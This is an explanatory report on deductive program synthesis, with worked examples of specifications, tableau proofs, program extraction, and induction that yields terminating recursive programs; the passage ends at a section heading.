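# Deductive program synthesis, certified AI-written code and the problem of the specification

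## Specifications, programs and proofs

Deductive program synthesis produces computer programs by proving theorems. A person writes in logic what a program should achieve. A theorem prover, software that searches for proofs, then tries to prove that a suitable output exists for every input. If it succeeds, the proof yields a program that computes the output and also shows that the program is correct.

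The idea dates from 1969. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, used the prover QA3 to write small LISP programs. Waldinger and Lee (1969), in *PROW*, presented a system that turned logical specifications into LISP programs which, by their account, needed no debugging. Manna and Waldinger (1978), in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*, attributed the trouble these early systems had with loops to the difficulty of fitting mathematical induction into their provers.

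For decades, deductive synthesis was mostly confined to research. NASA's Amphion system used a prover to construct software, including some for the Cassini mission to Saturn, but Waldinger (2025), in *Automating the Derivation of Unification Algorithms*, concedes that the method has had little effect on how people engineer software. Interest has revived because AI systems now write programs together with proofs that a machine can check.

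### What a specification contains

A specification is a logical statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. It contains no method for computing them. Manna and Waldinger's general form, with slightly different letters, is

*f*(*a*) ⇐ find *z* such that Q(*a*, *z*), where P(*a*).

Here *f* is the desired program, *a* is its input and *z* is its output. The precondition P defines which inputs the program must handle, and Q is the output condition. For every input *a* that meets the precondition, the program must find an output *z* such that Q(*a*, *z*) holds. The theorem to prove is that such a *z* always exists.

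Take the larger of two whole numbers *x* and *y*. Hozzová, Kovács and colleagues (2024), in *Program Synthesis in Saturation*, specify it this way:

*z* ≥ *x* and *z* ≥ *y* and (*z* = *x* or *z* = *y*).

For the inputs 3 and 7, the output 3 fails because it is smaller than 7. The output 8 is big enough but fails because it equals neither input, so only 7 passes. The prover Vampire derived the program "if *x* < *y* then *y*, else *x*" from this formula in 0.03 seconds. This is a toy example, and the time needed grows quickly with more inputs. The corresponding program for 23 numbers took 215 seconds, and for more than 23 Vampire reached its five-minute limit without finding a program.

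The precondition excludes little there, since any two whole numbers satisfy it. It matters more in Manna and Waldinger's example of the integer square root, where the output condition is that *z* is an integer with *z*² ≤ *n* < (*z* + 1)². For *n* = 10 the answer is 3, because 9 ≤ 10 < 16. For *n* = −1 there is no answer, since no integer has a square of −1 or less. The precondition that *n* is an integer and 0 ≤ *n* excludes such impossible cases. A program that meets this specification may therefore return nonsense, crash or run forever when given −1, and whoever uses the program has to make sure that the input satisfies the precondition.

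A specification can also leave a choice open. "Find a prime number larger than *a*" has infinitely many right answers for every *a*, and a program may return any of them.

Is it easier to write the specification than the program? Waldinger thinks it may be, because the specification leaves out the method. Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze (2025), in *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation*, a review of synthesis methods, take the opposite view: a complete and accurate specification is often as hard to write as the code, or harder. The answer seems to depend on the problem. The specification of the larger of two numbers is longer than the program. For sorting a list, Manna and Waldinger need only two conditions, that the output is in order and that it is a rearrangement of the input, and a good sorting program is a good deal longer than that. (Somebody still has to define "in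 order" and "rearrangement".)

The user must also declare which symbols the program may contain, because a specification may use concepts that nobody yet knows how to compute. Waldinger's example is a program that tests whether a number is prime. The specification can use the word "prime", but if the program could use it too, the prover could trivially answer "return true if the number is prime". Hozzová and colleagues tried this restriction on a problem from group theory, the algebra of operations that can be undone. They asked for the inverse of a product of two inverses, and barred the inverse operation from the program to rule out simply inverting the product. Vampire's solution was to multiply the two original elements in reverse order.

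### When a program satisfies its specification

A program *f* satisfies a specification if Q(*a*, *f*(*a*)) holds for every input *a* that meets the precondition. Waldinger's definition also requires this to follow from stated axioms about the subject, such as the laws of arithmetic or the properties of lists. This means the condition must be true in every model of the axioms, where a model is an interpretation that makes them all true.

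The proof for the larger of two numbers is easy to do by hand. If *x* < *y*, the program returns *y*, which is at least as large as both inputs and equals one of them. Otherwise *x* ≥ *y*, and the program returns *x*, which meets the same two conditions. These two cases cover every pair of whole numbers.

That program obviously stops, but programs with loops may not, so there are two kinds of correctness. A program is partially correct if its output is right whenever it stops, and totally correct if it also stops on every allowed input. Manna and Pnueli (1975) make this distinction in *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs* and extend an older proof method so that one argument can establish both correct output and termination.

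The older method comes from Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (October 1969), which set out rules for reasoning about programs line by line. One of Hoare's examples shows how much partial correctness leaves unproved. The program divides *x* by *y* through repeated subtraction. It starts with a remainder *r* equal to *x* and a quotient *q* of 0, and while *y* ≤ *r* it subtracts *y* from *r* and adds 1 to *q*. For 17 divided by 5, the remainder goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2, and the quotient ends at 3. Hoare proves in twelve formal steps that if the program finishes, *x* = *r* + *y* × *q* and *r* is smaller than *y*. All the numbers are non-negative integers, and the theorem has no further precondition.

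If *y* is 0, subtracting it leaves the remainder unchanged, so the loop never ends. The theorem is still true, because it only concerns what holds when the program finishes. By the same reasoning, a program that loops forever on every input is partially correct for any specification. Hoare acknowledged this, calling the property he had proved necessary but not sufficient for correctness. Total correctness requires the added precondition that *y* is greater than 0. Each pass then lowers the remainder by at least 1, and since the remainder is a non-negative integer, the loop must end.

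Besides infinite loops, Hoare lists other reasons a program may fail to finish: numbers too large for the machine, exhausted storage and time limits. He thought it probably better to leave these out of the proof and let the machine give a warning when it hits such a limit. Synthesis can deal with infinite loops while constructing the program. In DEDALUS, the system described in *Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1979), the rules ensured termination each time they added a recursive call, in which the program calls itself.

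### Testing, verification and synthesis

Most programmers gain confidence in a program by testing it on some inputs. Hoare remarked in 1969 that testing often took more than half the time of a project. Yet tests can usually cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Even a program that only picks the larger of two whole numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs if each number has 64 bits, a standard size on current machines. A computer that tried a billion of them a second would need around 10²² years to try them all. Edsger Dijkstra concluded in *Structured programming* that tests can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none, so a proof of correctness has to work from the text of the program.

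Verification is a proof of that kind about an existing program. *Proving Theorems About LISP Functions* describes an early automatic case, in which Boyer and Moore's software proved a sorting program correct. In synthesis, the prover receives only the specification, and the program is extracted from the proof.

Green showed how closely these tasks are related by expressing them all as questions about a single relation Q, where Q(*x*, *y*) means that *y* is an acceptable output for *x*. His smallest example was sorting two different numbers.

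| Task | Question for the prover | With pairs of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Check one answer | Does Q(*a*, *b*) hold? | Is (1, 2) the sorted form of (2, 1)? |
| Compute one answer | Is there a *y* with Q(*a*, *y*)? | What is the sorted form of (2, 1)? |
| Verify a program *g* | Does Q(*x*, *g*(*x*)) hold for every *x*? | Does *g* sort every pair? |
| Write a program | Is there, for every *x*, a *y* with Q(*x*, *y*)? | Which program sorts every pair? |

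Testing a program means running it on one input and then asking the question in the top row. For the question in the bottom row, QA3 produced a program that leaves a pair alone if it is in order and swaps it otherwise. This program is little more than a rewording of Green's definition of a sorted pair, which already consisted of those two cases. His specification for sorting a whole list did not lay out the cases in this way, but the user had to supply an induction principle tailored to the function, which is a large part of the work.

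Verification and synthesis also require different abilities in a prover. In 1978 Manna and Waldinger complained that the newer provers, including Boyer and Moore's, could handle induction but were useless for synthesis because they could no longer prove that something exists. A result about an algorithm can count as either verification or synthesis, depending on where the algorithm came from. Waldinger's example is unification, the task of making two expressions identical by replacing their variables. In 1985 Lawrence Paulson used an interactive proof checker to show that a unification algorithm published by Manna and Waldinger met its specification. Waldinger counts this as verification because Paulson took the algorithm as given.

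### Provers, proof assistants and coding agents

An automatic prover takes axioms and a conjecture and looks for a proof without further help. Vampire works by refutation. It assumes that the conjecture is false and draws consequences from that assumption and the axioms until it reaches a contradiction, which proves the conjecture. If it runs out of time first, the user learns very little, because the conjecture could still be true. *The Vampire Diary* (2025) describes the current system, which includes a synthesis mode that builds the program while searching for the proof. Researchers in this area long had no standard set of problems for comparing such tools. *Synthesis Benchmarks for Automated Reasoning* (Hajdu, Hozzová et al., 2025) provides one, with every problem in the form "for every input there exists an output".

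A person using a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), usually supplies the main ideas. They write definitions, a specification and a proof, often with automatic help on the routine parts, and the software checks every step. Rocq can also turn a suitable proof into a program in an ordinary language such as OCaml or Haskell. Certified code is code that comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets a stated specification. Arnania and colleagues give CompCert as the landmark example. It is a C compiler with a proof in Coq that the compiled program keeps the meaning of the original.

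A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little supervision. It is built around a language model, which has learned from huge amounts of existing text and code and usually takes its instructions in everyday language such as English. This process does not guarantee a correct program. Arnania and colleagues call the output of such models probabilistic solutions, in contrast to the provably correct code of the deductive tradition. An agent can test its own work, but its tests have the same limit as a human tester's.

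An AI agent can also write a proof. A proof assistant checks a proof in the same way whether a mathematician, a student or a language model wrote it, so in principle nobody would need to trust the agent. The first question of this report is whether a proof can certify code that an AI wrote. The answer depends on whether agents can find such proofs for programs of useful size, and on what the check does not cover.

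A certificate shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. Green wrote that programs produced by his method "have no errors", and Waldinger and Lee made much the same promise for PROW, but both claims hold only relative to the formula the user typed in. Hoare was more careful. He considered the most important property of a program to be whether it does what its user intends, and he offered proof as a way to establish this *if* the user can describe those intentions rigorously. A checker given only the formula and the proof cannot determine whether the formula matches what the user wanted.

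## How a proof of existence yields a program

Some proofs that an object exists also show how to find it. Euclid's proof that there is always a larger prime works this way. To find a prime larger than a number *a*, we multiply all the primes up to *a*, add 1, and take the smallest prime factor of the result. Dividing the result by any prime up to *a* leaves a remainder of 1, so this factor must be larger than *a*. For *a* = 5, the result is 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 31, which is prime, so the answer is 31. For *a* = 13, it is 30,031 = 59 × 509, so the answer is 59.

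The primes 31 and 59 are witnesses, the particular objects a proof supplies to show that something with a given property exists. Euclid's method for producing them is already a program, though a slow one, for the specification "find a prime number larger than *a*".

Program extraction means turning the witness in a proof of existence into an executable program. Two research traditions do this differently. Green, Manna and Waldinger used a prover that records the witness while searching for the proof. Logicians such as Howard and Martin-Löf designed systems in which a proof already is a program, so extraction only has to remove the parts that aren't needed for computation.

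### The deductive tableau

Manna and Waldinger described their method in a 1978 report, which a journal published in 1980. The method records the proof in a three-column table, which they later named the deductive tableau. One column holds assertions, which the prover may assume. Another holds goals, which it tries to prove. The third, the output column, holds pieces of the future program. Each row contains either an assertion or a goal, and may also contain an output.

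For the specification "find *z* such that Q(*a*, *z*), where P(*a*)", the table begins with the precondition P(*a*) as an assertion and Q(*a*, *z*) as a goal, with *z* in the output column next to the goal. The input *a* is a constant that stands for one arbitrary input, so the prover may not replace it. The output *z* is a variable, so the prover may replace it with any expression, but it must make the same replacement in the goal and the output column. As a result, once the prover has shown that a suitable *z* exists, the output column contains an expression for it.

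A goal with the output *t* beside it means that *t* is an acceptable output whenever the goal is true. Every rule adds rows for which this also holds, and Waldinger proves this for the main rules. The derivation ends when the prover reaches the goal "true" with an expression beside it that a computer can evaluate. Since "true" holds for every input, the expression is an acceptable output for every input.

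The output column has no effect on the proof. One of Manna and Waldinger's examples starts from the statement that a non-empty list consists of some list *y* followed by a single element *z*. The same proof gives a program that finds the last element if *z* is in the output column, or one that removes the last element if *y* is there.

### Unification and resolution

The prover finds its replacements by unification. For example, *X* + 2 and 5 + *Y* become identical if 5 replaces *X* and 2 replaces *Y*. No replacement makes *X* + 2 and *X* + 3 identical. Provers look for the most general solution, which replaces no more than necessary.

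Resolution combines two statements by splitting on whether a third statement is true. For example, we can conclude from "it is raining or the match is on" and "it is not raining or the road is wet" that the match is on or the road is wet, without knowing whether it is raining.

The original rule required statements in a standard form. Manna and Waldinger's version works on formulas of any shape. Suppose two goals contain the same part P, perhaps after unification. The prover replaces P with "true" in one goal and with "false" in the other, and joins the results with "and" to make a new goal. If the old outputs were *t*₁ and *t*₂, the new output is

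if P then *t*₁ else *t*₂.

To see why this is right, suppose the new goal is true. If P is also true, then the goal in which "true" replaced P was already true before the replacement, so *t*₁ is acceptable. If P is false, the same reasoning applies to the other goal, so *t*₂ is acceptable. The program therefore tests P to choose between *t*₁ and *t*₂, and this test corresponds to the case split in the proof.

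The prover can also resolve a goal against an assertion. It replaces the shared part with "true" in the goal and "false" in the assertion, and adds the negation of what remains of the assertion to the goal. Background facts such as *u* = *u* have no output, because they are never false and the program needs no answer for that case. When the assertion is one of these facts, the new row keeps the goal's output without adding an "if".

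### The larger of two numbers, row by row

These rules are enough to derive a program that finds the larger of two whole numbers *a* and *b*. Rows 1 to 3 below are background facts, and row 4 is the specification.

| Row | Assertion | Goal | Output | From rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *u* = *u* | | | |
| 2 | *u* ≥ *u* | | | |
| 3 | *u* ≥ *v* or *v* ≥ *u* | | | |
| 4 | | *z* ≥ *a* and *z* ≥ *b* and (*z* = *a* or *z* = *b*) | *z* | |
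| 5 | | *a* ≥ *a* and *a* ≥ *b* | *a* | 4 and 1 |
| 6 | | *a* ≥ *b* | *a* | 5 and 2 |
| 7 | | *b* ≥ *a* and *b* ≥ *b* | *b* | 4 and 1 |
| 8 | | *b* ≥ *a* | *b* | 7 and 2 |
| 9 | | not (*a* ≥ *b*) | *b* | 8 and 3 |
| 10 | | true | if *a* ≥ *b* then *a* else *b* | 6 and 9 |

The prover gets row 5 by unifying "*z* = *a*" in row 4 with "*u* = *u*" in row 1, replacing both *z* and *u* with *a*. This changes every *z* in row 4, including the one in the output column. The equation becomes "true", which makes the whole bracket true and leaves the conditions *a* ≥ *a* and *a* ≥ *b*. Row 2 establishes *a* ≥ *a*, so row 6 gives a partial answer, which is that the program may return *a* if *a* is at least *b*.

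The prover then goes back to row 4 and unifies "*z* = *b*" with row 1 instead. This leads to row 8, which allows the program to return *b* if *b* is at least *a*.

A person sees at once that these two cases cover everything, but the prover has to derive this from row 3. It replaces *u* with *a* and *v* with *b*, which gives "*a* ≥ *b* or *b* ≥ *a*". Resolving this with row 8 removes *b* ≥ *a* and leaves the goal "not (*a* ≥ *b*)" as row 9. Rows 6 and 9 both contain *a* ≥ *b*. Replacing it with "true" in row 6 and "false" in row 9 gives the new goal "true and not false", which simplifies to "true". The outputs *a* and *b* become the two branches of the program.

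The prover cannot derive a program without row 3, even though that row looks too obvious to mention. Suppose "≥" meant "is a multiple of". Rows 1 and 2 would still hold, and the prover could still reach row 8. But row 3 would be false, because neither 4 nor 6 is a multiple of the other. The prover would have two correct partial answers and no way to complete them. This is the right result, because no acceptable output exists for 4 and 6.

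### Answer literals

Green's 1969 system did similar bookkeeping with an "answer literal". Like Vampire, his prover worked by refutation on clauses, which are lists of simple statements joined by "or". It began by assuming that no acceptable output exists, and Green attached an extra item, answer(*z*), to this assumption. The prover never reasoned about this item, but whenever it replaced *z* with another term, it made the same replacement in the item. If it reached a clause containing only answer(*t*), it had refuted the assumption, and *t* was the witness.

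In the example above, this method turns row 6 into "not (*a* ≥ *b*), or answer(*a*)" and row 8 into "not (*b* ≥ *a*), or answer(*b*)". Ordinary resolution with row 3 then gives "answer(*a*) or answer(*b*)". The proof is finished, but it establishes only that one of the two numbers is right, not which one. Hozzová and colleagues call this a disjunctive answer, as opposed to a definite answer, which has a single term.

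They describe a modified resolution rule that prevents this. When both clauses contain an answer literal, the rule merges the two literals into one that contains an "if". Row 9 corresponds to the clause "*a* ≥ *b*, or answer(*b*)". Resolving it with the clause for row 6 gives answer(if *a* ≥ *b* then *a* else *b*), the same program as before.

Vampire can also store the program's branches separately. Once it has derived "not (*a* ≥ *b*), or answer(*a*)", it records the branch "if *a* ≥ *b* then *a*", deletes the answer literal and continues with "not (*a* ≥ *b*)" as a new assumption. When it reaches a contradiction, it assembles the program from the branches that the proof used. This keeps large nested "if" expressions, which might slow the prover down, out of the search.

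An answer literal and an output column differ little mathematically, but Manna and Waldinger had other reasons for avoiding clauses. In *Special Relations in Program-Synthetic Deduction* (1982), they complain that conversion to clauses can make a theorem explode in size and lose its intuitive content. They found conversion especially awkward in proofs by induction, because it may scatter the induction hypothesis over several clauses, where it is hard to recognise. Waldinger now runs his derivations on a clause-based prover, Snark, for efficiency, and uses the tableau to explain the results to people.

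### Existence without a method

Unlike Euclid's proof, some proofs in ordinary mathematics contain no recipe for finding the thing they prove exists. For example, a specification might require, for every program *p*, a number *z* that is 1 if *p* eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. Such a *z* always exists, because either *p* halts and *z* is 1, or *p* runs forever and *z* is 0.

Nobody can write a program that finds *z* for every *p*. Alan Turing proved this in 1936, and the idea is short. Suppose there were such a program. Then one could write another program that uses it to look up its own answer and does the opposite, running forever if the answer is 1 and stopping if it is 0. Either answer would be wrong. (For any single *p* there is no difficulty, since either "return 1" or "return 0" is correct. The trouble is that no one program chooses correctly every time.)

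The tableau rules described so far do not prevent this proof, which has the same form as the proof for the larger of two numbers. The prover gets the goal "*p* halts" with the output 1 and the goal "*p* does not halt" with the output 0. Resolution combines them:

| Goal | Output |
|---|---|
| *p* halts | 1 |
| *p* does not halt | 0 |
| true | if *p* halts then 1 else 0 |

The theorem is true and the proof is valid, but the last output is useless because no computer can carry out the test. *Fundamentals Of Deductive Program Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1992) therefore requires a proof to be "sufficiently constructive", meaning that it must give a method for computing the output.

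Manna and Waldinger enforce this through the output column. They call a symbol primitive if the user allows it in the program, and a derivation counts as finished only if all the symbols in its output are primitive. They say this excludes "for all", "there exists", conditions that no program can test, and functions that no program can compute. Row 10 counts as a finished program because "≥" is primitive, but the last row of the halting proof doesn't, because "halts" is not primitive. The prover can keep searching, but it will never find an acceptable program, because such a program would decide which programs halt.

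The rule also blocks a simpler trick. If an axiom states that every number has a larger prime, a prover will usually introduce a name for that prime, such as *g*(*a*), where *g* is called a Skolem function. Without the rule, the prover could answer a request for a larger prime with "*g*(*a*)", which just means "the larger prime that exists according to the axiom". Waldinger points out that most Skolem functions are not primitive for this reason. But the prover relies on the user to declare which symbols are primitive, so a user who declared "halts" to be primitive would get the useless program.

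The rest of the proof may use non-primitive symbols, provided they do not end up in the program. *Completeness of Synthesis under Realizability Assumptions using Superposition* (Hajdu, Hozzová and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a conference timetable. A workshop on Vampire takes place on Friday and one called PAAR on Saturday, and today is one of those days. The program must name a workshop that is on today without using the predicate "is on today". The obvious solution is "if today is Friday then Vampire else PAAR".

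Even here the earlier Vampire method can get stuck. If the prover uses its facts about the days too early, it derives "the Vampire workshop is on today, or the answer is PAAR". To continue, it would need a program that tests whether the Vampire workshop is on today, which is forbidden. Hajdu and colleagues solve this by making the prover handle statements containing forbidden symbols first. They also add a rule that separates the permitted parts of such statements from the forbidden ones.

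A completeness theorem shows that, with both changes, the method will find a permitted program without recursion that meets the specification if one exists. So the restriction on symbols need not prevent the prover from finding such a program. The theorem does not limit how long the search may take, and it does not cover recursive programs, which require proofs by induction.

### Propositions as types

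The second tradition builds the restriction into the logic. William Howard described the central idea in a manuscript of 1969, published in 1980 as *The Formulae-as-Types Notion of Construction*. A type is a kind of data, such as "integer" or "list of integers". Howard showed that one can treat a proposition as a type too, with its proofs as the data of that type. The logic is constructive logic, in which a proof of a statement has to contain the following:

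| Statement | What a proof consists of |
|---|---|
| A and B | a pair: a proof of A and a proof of B |
| A or B | a proof of one of them, marked to show which |
| if A then B | a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B |
| for all *a*, P(*a*) | a function that takes *a* and returns a proof of P(*a*) |
| there is a *z* with Q(*z*) | a pair: an object *z* and a proof of Q(*z*) |

The last two lines together imply that a proof of "for all *a* there is a *z* with Q(*a*, *z*)" is a function that takes an input *a* and returns an acceptable output *z*, along with evidence that *z* is acceptable. The proof contains the witness *z*, so there is no need for an output column.

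During the 1970s, Per Martin-Löf developed this idea into a full theory in which a type can depend on a value, as in "proofs that *z* is at least *a*". In *Constructive Mathematics and Computer Programming* (1982) he argued that such a theory could serve as a programming language. Joseph Bates and Robert Constable put the idea into practice at Cornell University. Their paper *Proofs as Programs* (1985) describes PRL, a system in which a person builds a constructive proof with the computer's help and then runs it.

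The proof for the larger of two numbers becomes a function of *a* and *b*. The function first needs a proof of "*a* ≥ *b* or not *a* ≥ *b*". By the table, this consists of a proof of one side and a mark showing which side it proves, so it amounts to the result of comparing the numbers. If *a* ≥ *b*, the function returns *a* with proofs that *a* ≥ *a*, that *a* ≥ *b* and that *a* equals one of the inputs. Otherwise it returns *b* with the corresponding proofs. Extraction erases the proofs and leaves "if *a* ≥ *b* then *a* else *b*".

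In constructive logic, the halting proof fails at its first step. Proving "for every program *p*, either *p* halts or it does not" would require a function that takes any program and returns whether it halts. This function would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. Ordinary logic accepts the statement because it includes the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. Constructive logic does not assume this law in general, but allows it wherever there is a method for deciding, as there is for comparing two whole numbers.

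Christine Paulin-Mohring designed Rocq's extraction in the late 1980s, and Pierre Letouzey later redesigned it. Rocq puts logical statements in a category called Prop, separate from data. Extraction erases the proofs of these statements and keeps the data. This is safe only if the program's choices don't depend on the erased proofs, so Rocq generally forbids a function from inspecting a proof in Prop to decide which data to return.

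Rocq has two versions of "there is a *z* with Q(*z*)". The ordinary one belongs to Prop, so extraction discards its witness. To get a program, the user has to state the theorem with the other version, in which *z* counts as data and only the evidence about it belongs to Prop. The user can add excluded middle as an axiom for statements in Prop and still extract programs, because the axiom then only affects evidence. If the user instead assumes a function that decides every statement and returns the result as data, extraction leaves a gap in the program for someone to fill with working code, which is impossible in the halting example.

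Extraction removes proofs about inputs as well as outputs. A square-root function in Rocq might take a number *n* and a proof that *n* is not negative. The extracted function takes only *n*, so other code can call it with −1.

### What remains for the person

Since the person using a proof assistant supplies the main ideas of the proof, they also choose the algorithm. For example, one proof that every list has a sorted rearrangement gives insertion sort, which is slow on long lists, and another gives merge sort, which is much faster. But people often write the program first, in the proof assistant's own language, and then prove it correct. Most of the CompCert compiler was written this way. By the distinction drawn earlier, this is verification, and extraction is mainly used to translate the finished program into OCaml.

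Deductive synthesis aims to automate the argument too. The prover chooses the case splits and replacements, and therefore the algorithm. Waldinger (2020), in *Deductive Synthesis of the Unification Algorithm*, notes that each specification has many proofs, each with a corresponding program. Some of these programs may be far better than others, and the basic rules do not favor fast ones.

Automation requires a large search. Manna and Waldinger had no implementation in 1978 and deliberately left open how a prover should choose its next step. They did offer a rule that reduces the choices, based on how many negations surround each part of a formula. In their example, one goal and one assertion allow four resolution steps, and the rule excludes in advance the three that lead to the useless goal "false".

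The person still has to provide the specification, the list of primitive symbols and the background facts. A false background fact can make the program wrong, so Waldinger separately proved every added fact that was not an axiom, either by hand or with another tableau proof. The person may also have to strengthen the specification, because a proof by induction sometimes succeeds only for a stronger theorem than the one wanted. For the unification algorithm, Waldinger had to add a condition on the output to the specification because he did not know how to make a machine discover it.

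Leon, a system from the Swiss university EPFL, divides the work more flexibly. It lets programmers write part of a function and mark the rest with the word "choose" and a condition the result must meet (Kneuss, Kuncak and colleagues, 2013, *On Integrating Deductive Synthesis and Verification Systems*). Leon can fill the gap, or break the problem up and return the parts it could not solve. It generated addition and multiplication functions for a simple representation of whole numbers in under three seconds each.

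Most of the remaining effort can go into writing the condition. Kneuss and colleagues wanted a function that splits a list into two halves, and first required only that the two parts together have the same contents as the original. Leon instantly produced a function that returns the whole list and an empty one. They added that the lengths may differ by at most one, and Leon produced a function that returns the whole list twice. After they also required the lengths to add up to that of the original, Leon produced a useful function that assigns the elements alternately to the two parts.

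Even the third condition allows some wrong answers, because it compares contents as sets, which ignore repetition. For the list 1, 1, 2, it allows the answer "1, 2" and "2", in which a 2 has replaced one of the 1s. Leon's program happens not to make this mistake.

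## How Noetherian induction produces recursion that stops

The program that finds the larger of two numbers makes one comparison and returns. Most useful programs have to repeat something, such as a subtraction or a step along a list, a number of times that depends on the input. This repetition comes from mathematical induction, which Manna and Waldinger built into their tableau in a form that also proves that the program stops. Splitting the proof into cases cannot produce it, because a proof with three cases gives a program with three branches, however large the input is.

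### Well-founded relations

Noetherian induction works for any kind of data with a well-founded relation ≺, where *x* ≺ *y* means "*x* is smaller than *y*". The relation is well-founded if there is no infinite sequence *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂, … in which each member is smaller than the one before.

"Less than" is well-founded on the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A descending sequence that starts at 17 has at most 18 members, because it cannot go below 0. "Is a proper subset of" is well-founded on finite sets, because each set in a descending sequence has at least one element fewer than the set before it.

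"Less than" on all the integers is not well-founded, because 0, −1, −2, … descends forever. A lower limit doesn't always prevent this, because the fractions 1, ½, ¼, ⅛, … are all greater than 0 and also descend forever.

Nothing can be smaller than itself under a well-founded relation, since *x*, *x*, *x*, … would then be an infinite descending sequence. But the relation need not be transitive. Waldinger's example is the relation that holds only between a natural number and the next one. Under this relation, 3 is smaller than 4 and 4 is smaller than 5, but 3 is not smaller than 5.

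### The induction principle

Noetherian induction, named after the mathematician Emmy Noether, is also known as well-founded induction. Suppose we want to prove a claim C(*a*) for every *a*. The principle lets us assume, while proving C(*a*), that C(*x*) already holds for every *x* ≺ *a*. This assumption is the induction hypothesis. Written out, the principle is:

If, for every *a*, C(*a*) follows from "C(*x*) for all *x* ≺ *a*", then C(*a*) holds for every *a*.

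There is no separate base case, because when *a* is 0, no natural number is smaller and we have to prove C(0) without any help from the hypothesis. If ≺ relates each number only to the next, the principle becomes the induction taught in schools, which goes from *n* to *n* + 1. If ≺ is "less than", we can assume the claim for all smaller numbers.

To prove the principle, suppose the condition holds but C(*a*₀) is false for some *a*₀. If C were true of everything smaller than *a*₀, the condition would make C(*a*₀) true. So there must be some *a*₁ ≺ *a*₀ for which C(*a*₁) is false. The same reasoning gives an *a*₂ ≺ *a*₁ for which C(*a*₂) is false, then an *a*₃, and so on forever. This is an infinite descending sequence, which a well-founded relation doesn't have, so there is no such *a*₀.

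Suppose someone wants a program *f* that takes any integer *a* and returns a prime larger than 100. They try induction using "less than" on all the integers, which is not well-founded, and assume that *f*(*a* − 1) is already such a prime. Then *f*(*a*) can return the same number, which completes the induction step. The choice of relation is the proof's only mistake, but the resulting program, *f*(*a*) = *f*(*a* − 1), counts down forever.

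### From the hypothesis to a recursive call

In synthesis, the claim to prove is that every allowed input has an acceptable output. With P as the precondition and Q as the output condition, the prover adds the induction hypothesis to the tableau as an assertion:

if *x* ≺ *a* and P(*x*), then Q(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

Here *f* is the program under construction. The assertion means that *f* already works on every allowed input smaller than *a*. Suppose the prover reaches the goal of finding an acceptable output for some other input *t*. It can resolve this goal with the assertion, and unification then puts *f*(*t*), a recursive call, in the output column. The prover must still prove, as new goals, that *t* is an allowed input and that *t* ≺ *a*.

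The proof can rely on a program that doesn't exist yet without being circular, because the induction hypothesis covers only smaller inputs. The answers for those may depend on the answers for still smaller ones, but this cannot continue forever because the relation is well-founded. Eventually the program reaches inputs that it answers without calling itself.

Termination follows for the same reason. If *f*(*a*₀) called *f*(*a*₁), which called *f*(*a*₂), and so on without end, the inputs would form an infinite descending sequence. By proving *t* ≺ *a* for each recursive call, the prover has therefore also proved that the recursion stops. (This assumes that everything else in the program stops, which is part of what it means for a symbol to be primitive.)

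If the prover does not use the induction hypothesis, the program has no recursion. Manna and Waldinger saw handling recursion and termination together as an advantage over their earlier system DEDALUS, which formed recursive calls with one mechanism and used a separate theorem prover for questions such as termination. They reported that DEDALUS could not synthesize a program for integer division.

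### Integer division in full

Let *n* and *d* be natural numbers, with *d* positive. The program should find natural numbers *q* and *r* such that

*n* = *q* × *d* + *r* and *r* < *d*.

The background facts include two rules that define multiplication, 0 × *d* = 0 and (*k* + 1) × *d* = *k* × *d* + *d*. The prover can apply either to *q* × *d*.

The rule for 0 replaces *q* with 0. The goal becomes "*n* = *r* and *r* < *d*", and replacing *r* with *n* leaves only *n* < *d*. So the program may return (0, *n*) if *n* is less than *d*.

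The other rule replaces *q* with *k* + 1, which gives *n* = *k* × *d* + *d* + *r*. If *d* is no larger than *n*, we can subtract it from both sides:

*n* − *d* = *k* × *d* + *r* and *r* < *d*.

This is the original goal again, with *n* − *d* in place of *n* and *k* in place of *q*. Manna and Waldinger introduce the induction hypothesis when a goal recurs like this. A prover could add hypotheses for other goals too, but most would be irrelevant and would hinder the search.

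By the hypothesis, divide(*n* − *d*, *d*) returns a suitable *k* and *r* if three conditions hold:

- *n* − *d* is a natural number, so *d* ≤ *n*.
- *d* is positive, because the recursive call must also satisfy the precondition.
- The pair (*n* − *d*, *d*) is smaller than the pair (*n*, *d*).

Suppose one pair counts as smaller than another if its first number is smaller. The last condition then becomes *n* − *d* < *n*, which is true because *d* is positive. The middle condition also follows from the precondition, so the only remaining condition is *d* ≤ *n*. When it holds, the program may return (*k* + 1, *r*).

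Since either *n* < *d* or *d* ≤ *n*, the two partial answers cover every allowed input, and resolution joins them:

divide(*n*, *d*) = if *n* < *d* then (0, *n*), else (*k* + 1, *r*), where (*k*, *r*) = divide(*n* − *d*, *d*).

For *n* = 17 and *d* = 5, the program makes three recursive calls. It then returns the results from the bottom row of the table to the top, adding 1 to the quotient each time.

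| Call | Is *n* < *d*? | Next call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| divide(17, 5) | no | divide(12, 5) | (3, 2) |
| divide(12, 5) | no | divide(7, 5) | (2, 2) |
| divide(7, 5) | no | divide(2, 5) | (1, 2) |
| divide(2, 5) | yes | none | (0, 2) |

The answer (3, 2) is right, since 17 = 3 × 5 + 2. Manna and Waldinger's own derivation has 19 rows and returns only the quotient. The same proof gives a remainder program if the output column holds the remainder instead.

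A different relation can lead to a different algorithm. Suppose the relation only allows a recursive call from *n* to *n* − 1. If *n* is 0, the answer is (0, 0). Otherwise, let (*k*, *r*) be the answer for *n* − 1, so that *n* = *k* × *d* + (*r* + 1). If *r* + 1 is less than *d*, the program returns (*k*, *r* + 1). If not, *r* + 1 equals *d*, and the program returns (*k* + 1, 0). This program satisfies the same specification but counts up to *n* one at a time, so it needs 17 recursive calls for *n* = 17, while the other program needs three.

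### Dropping the precondition

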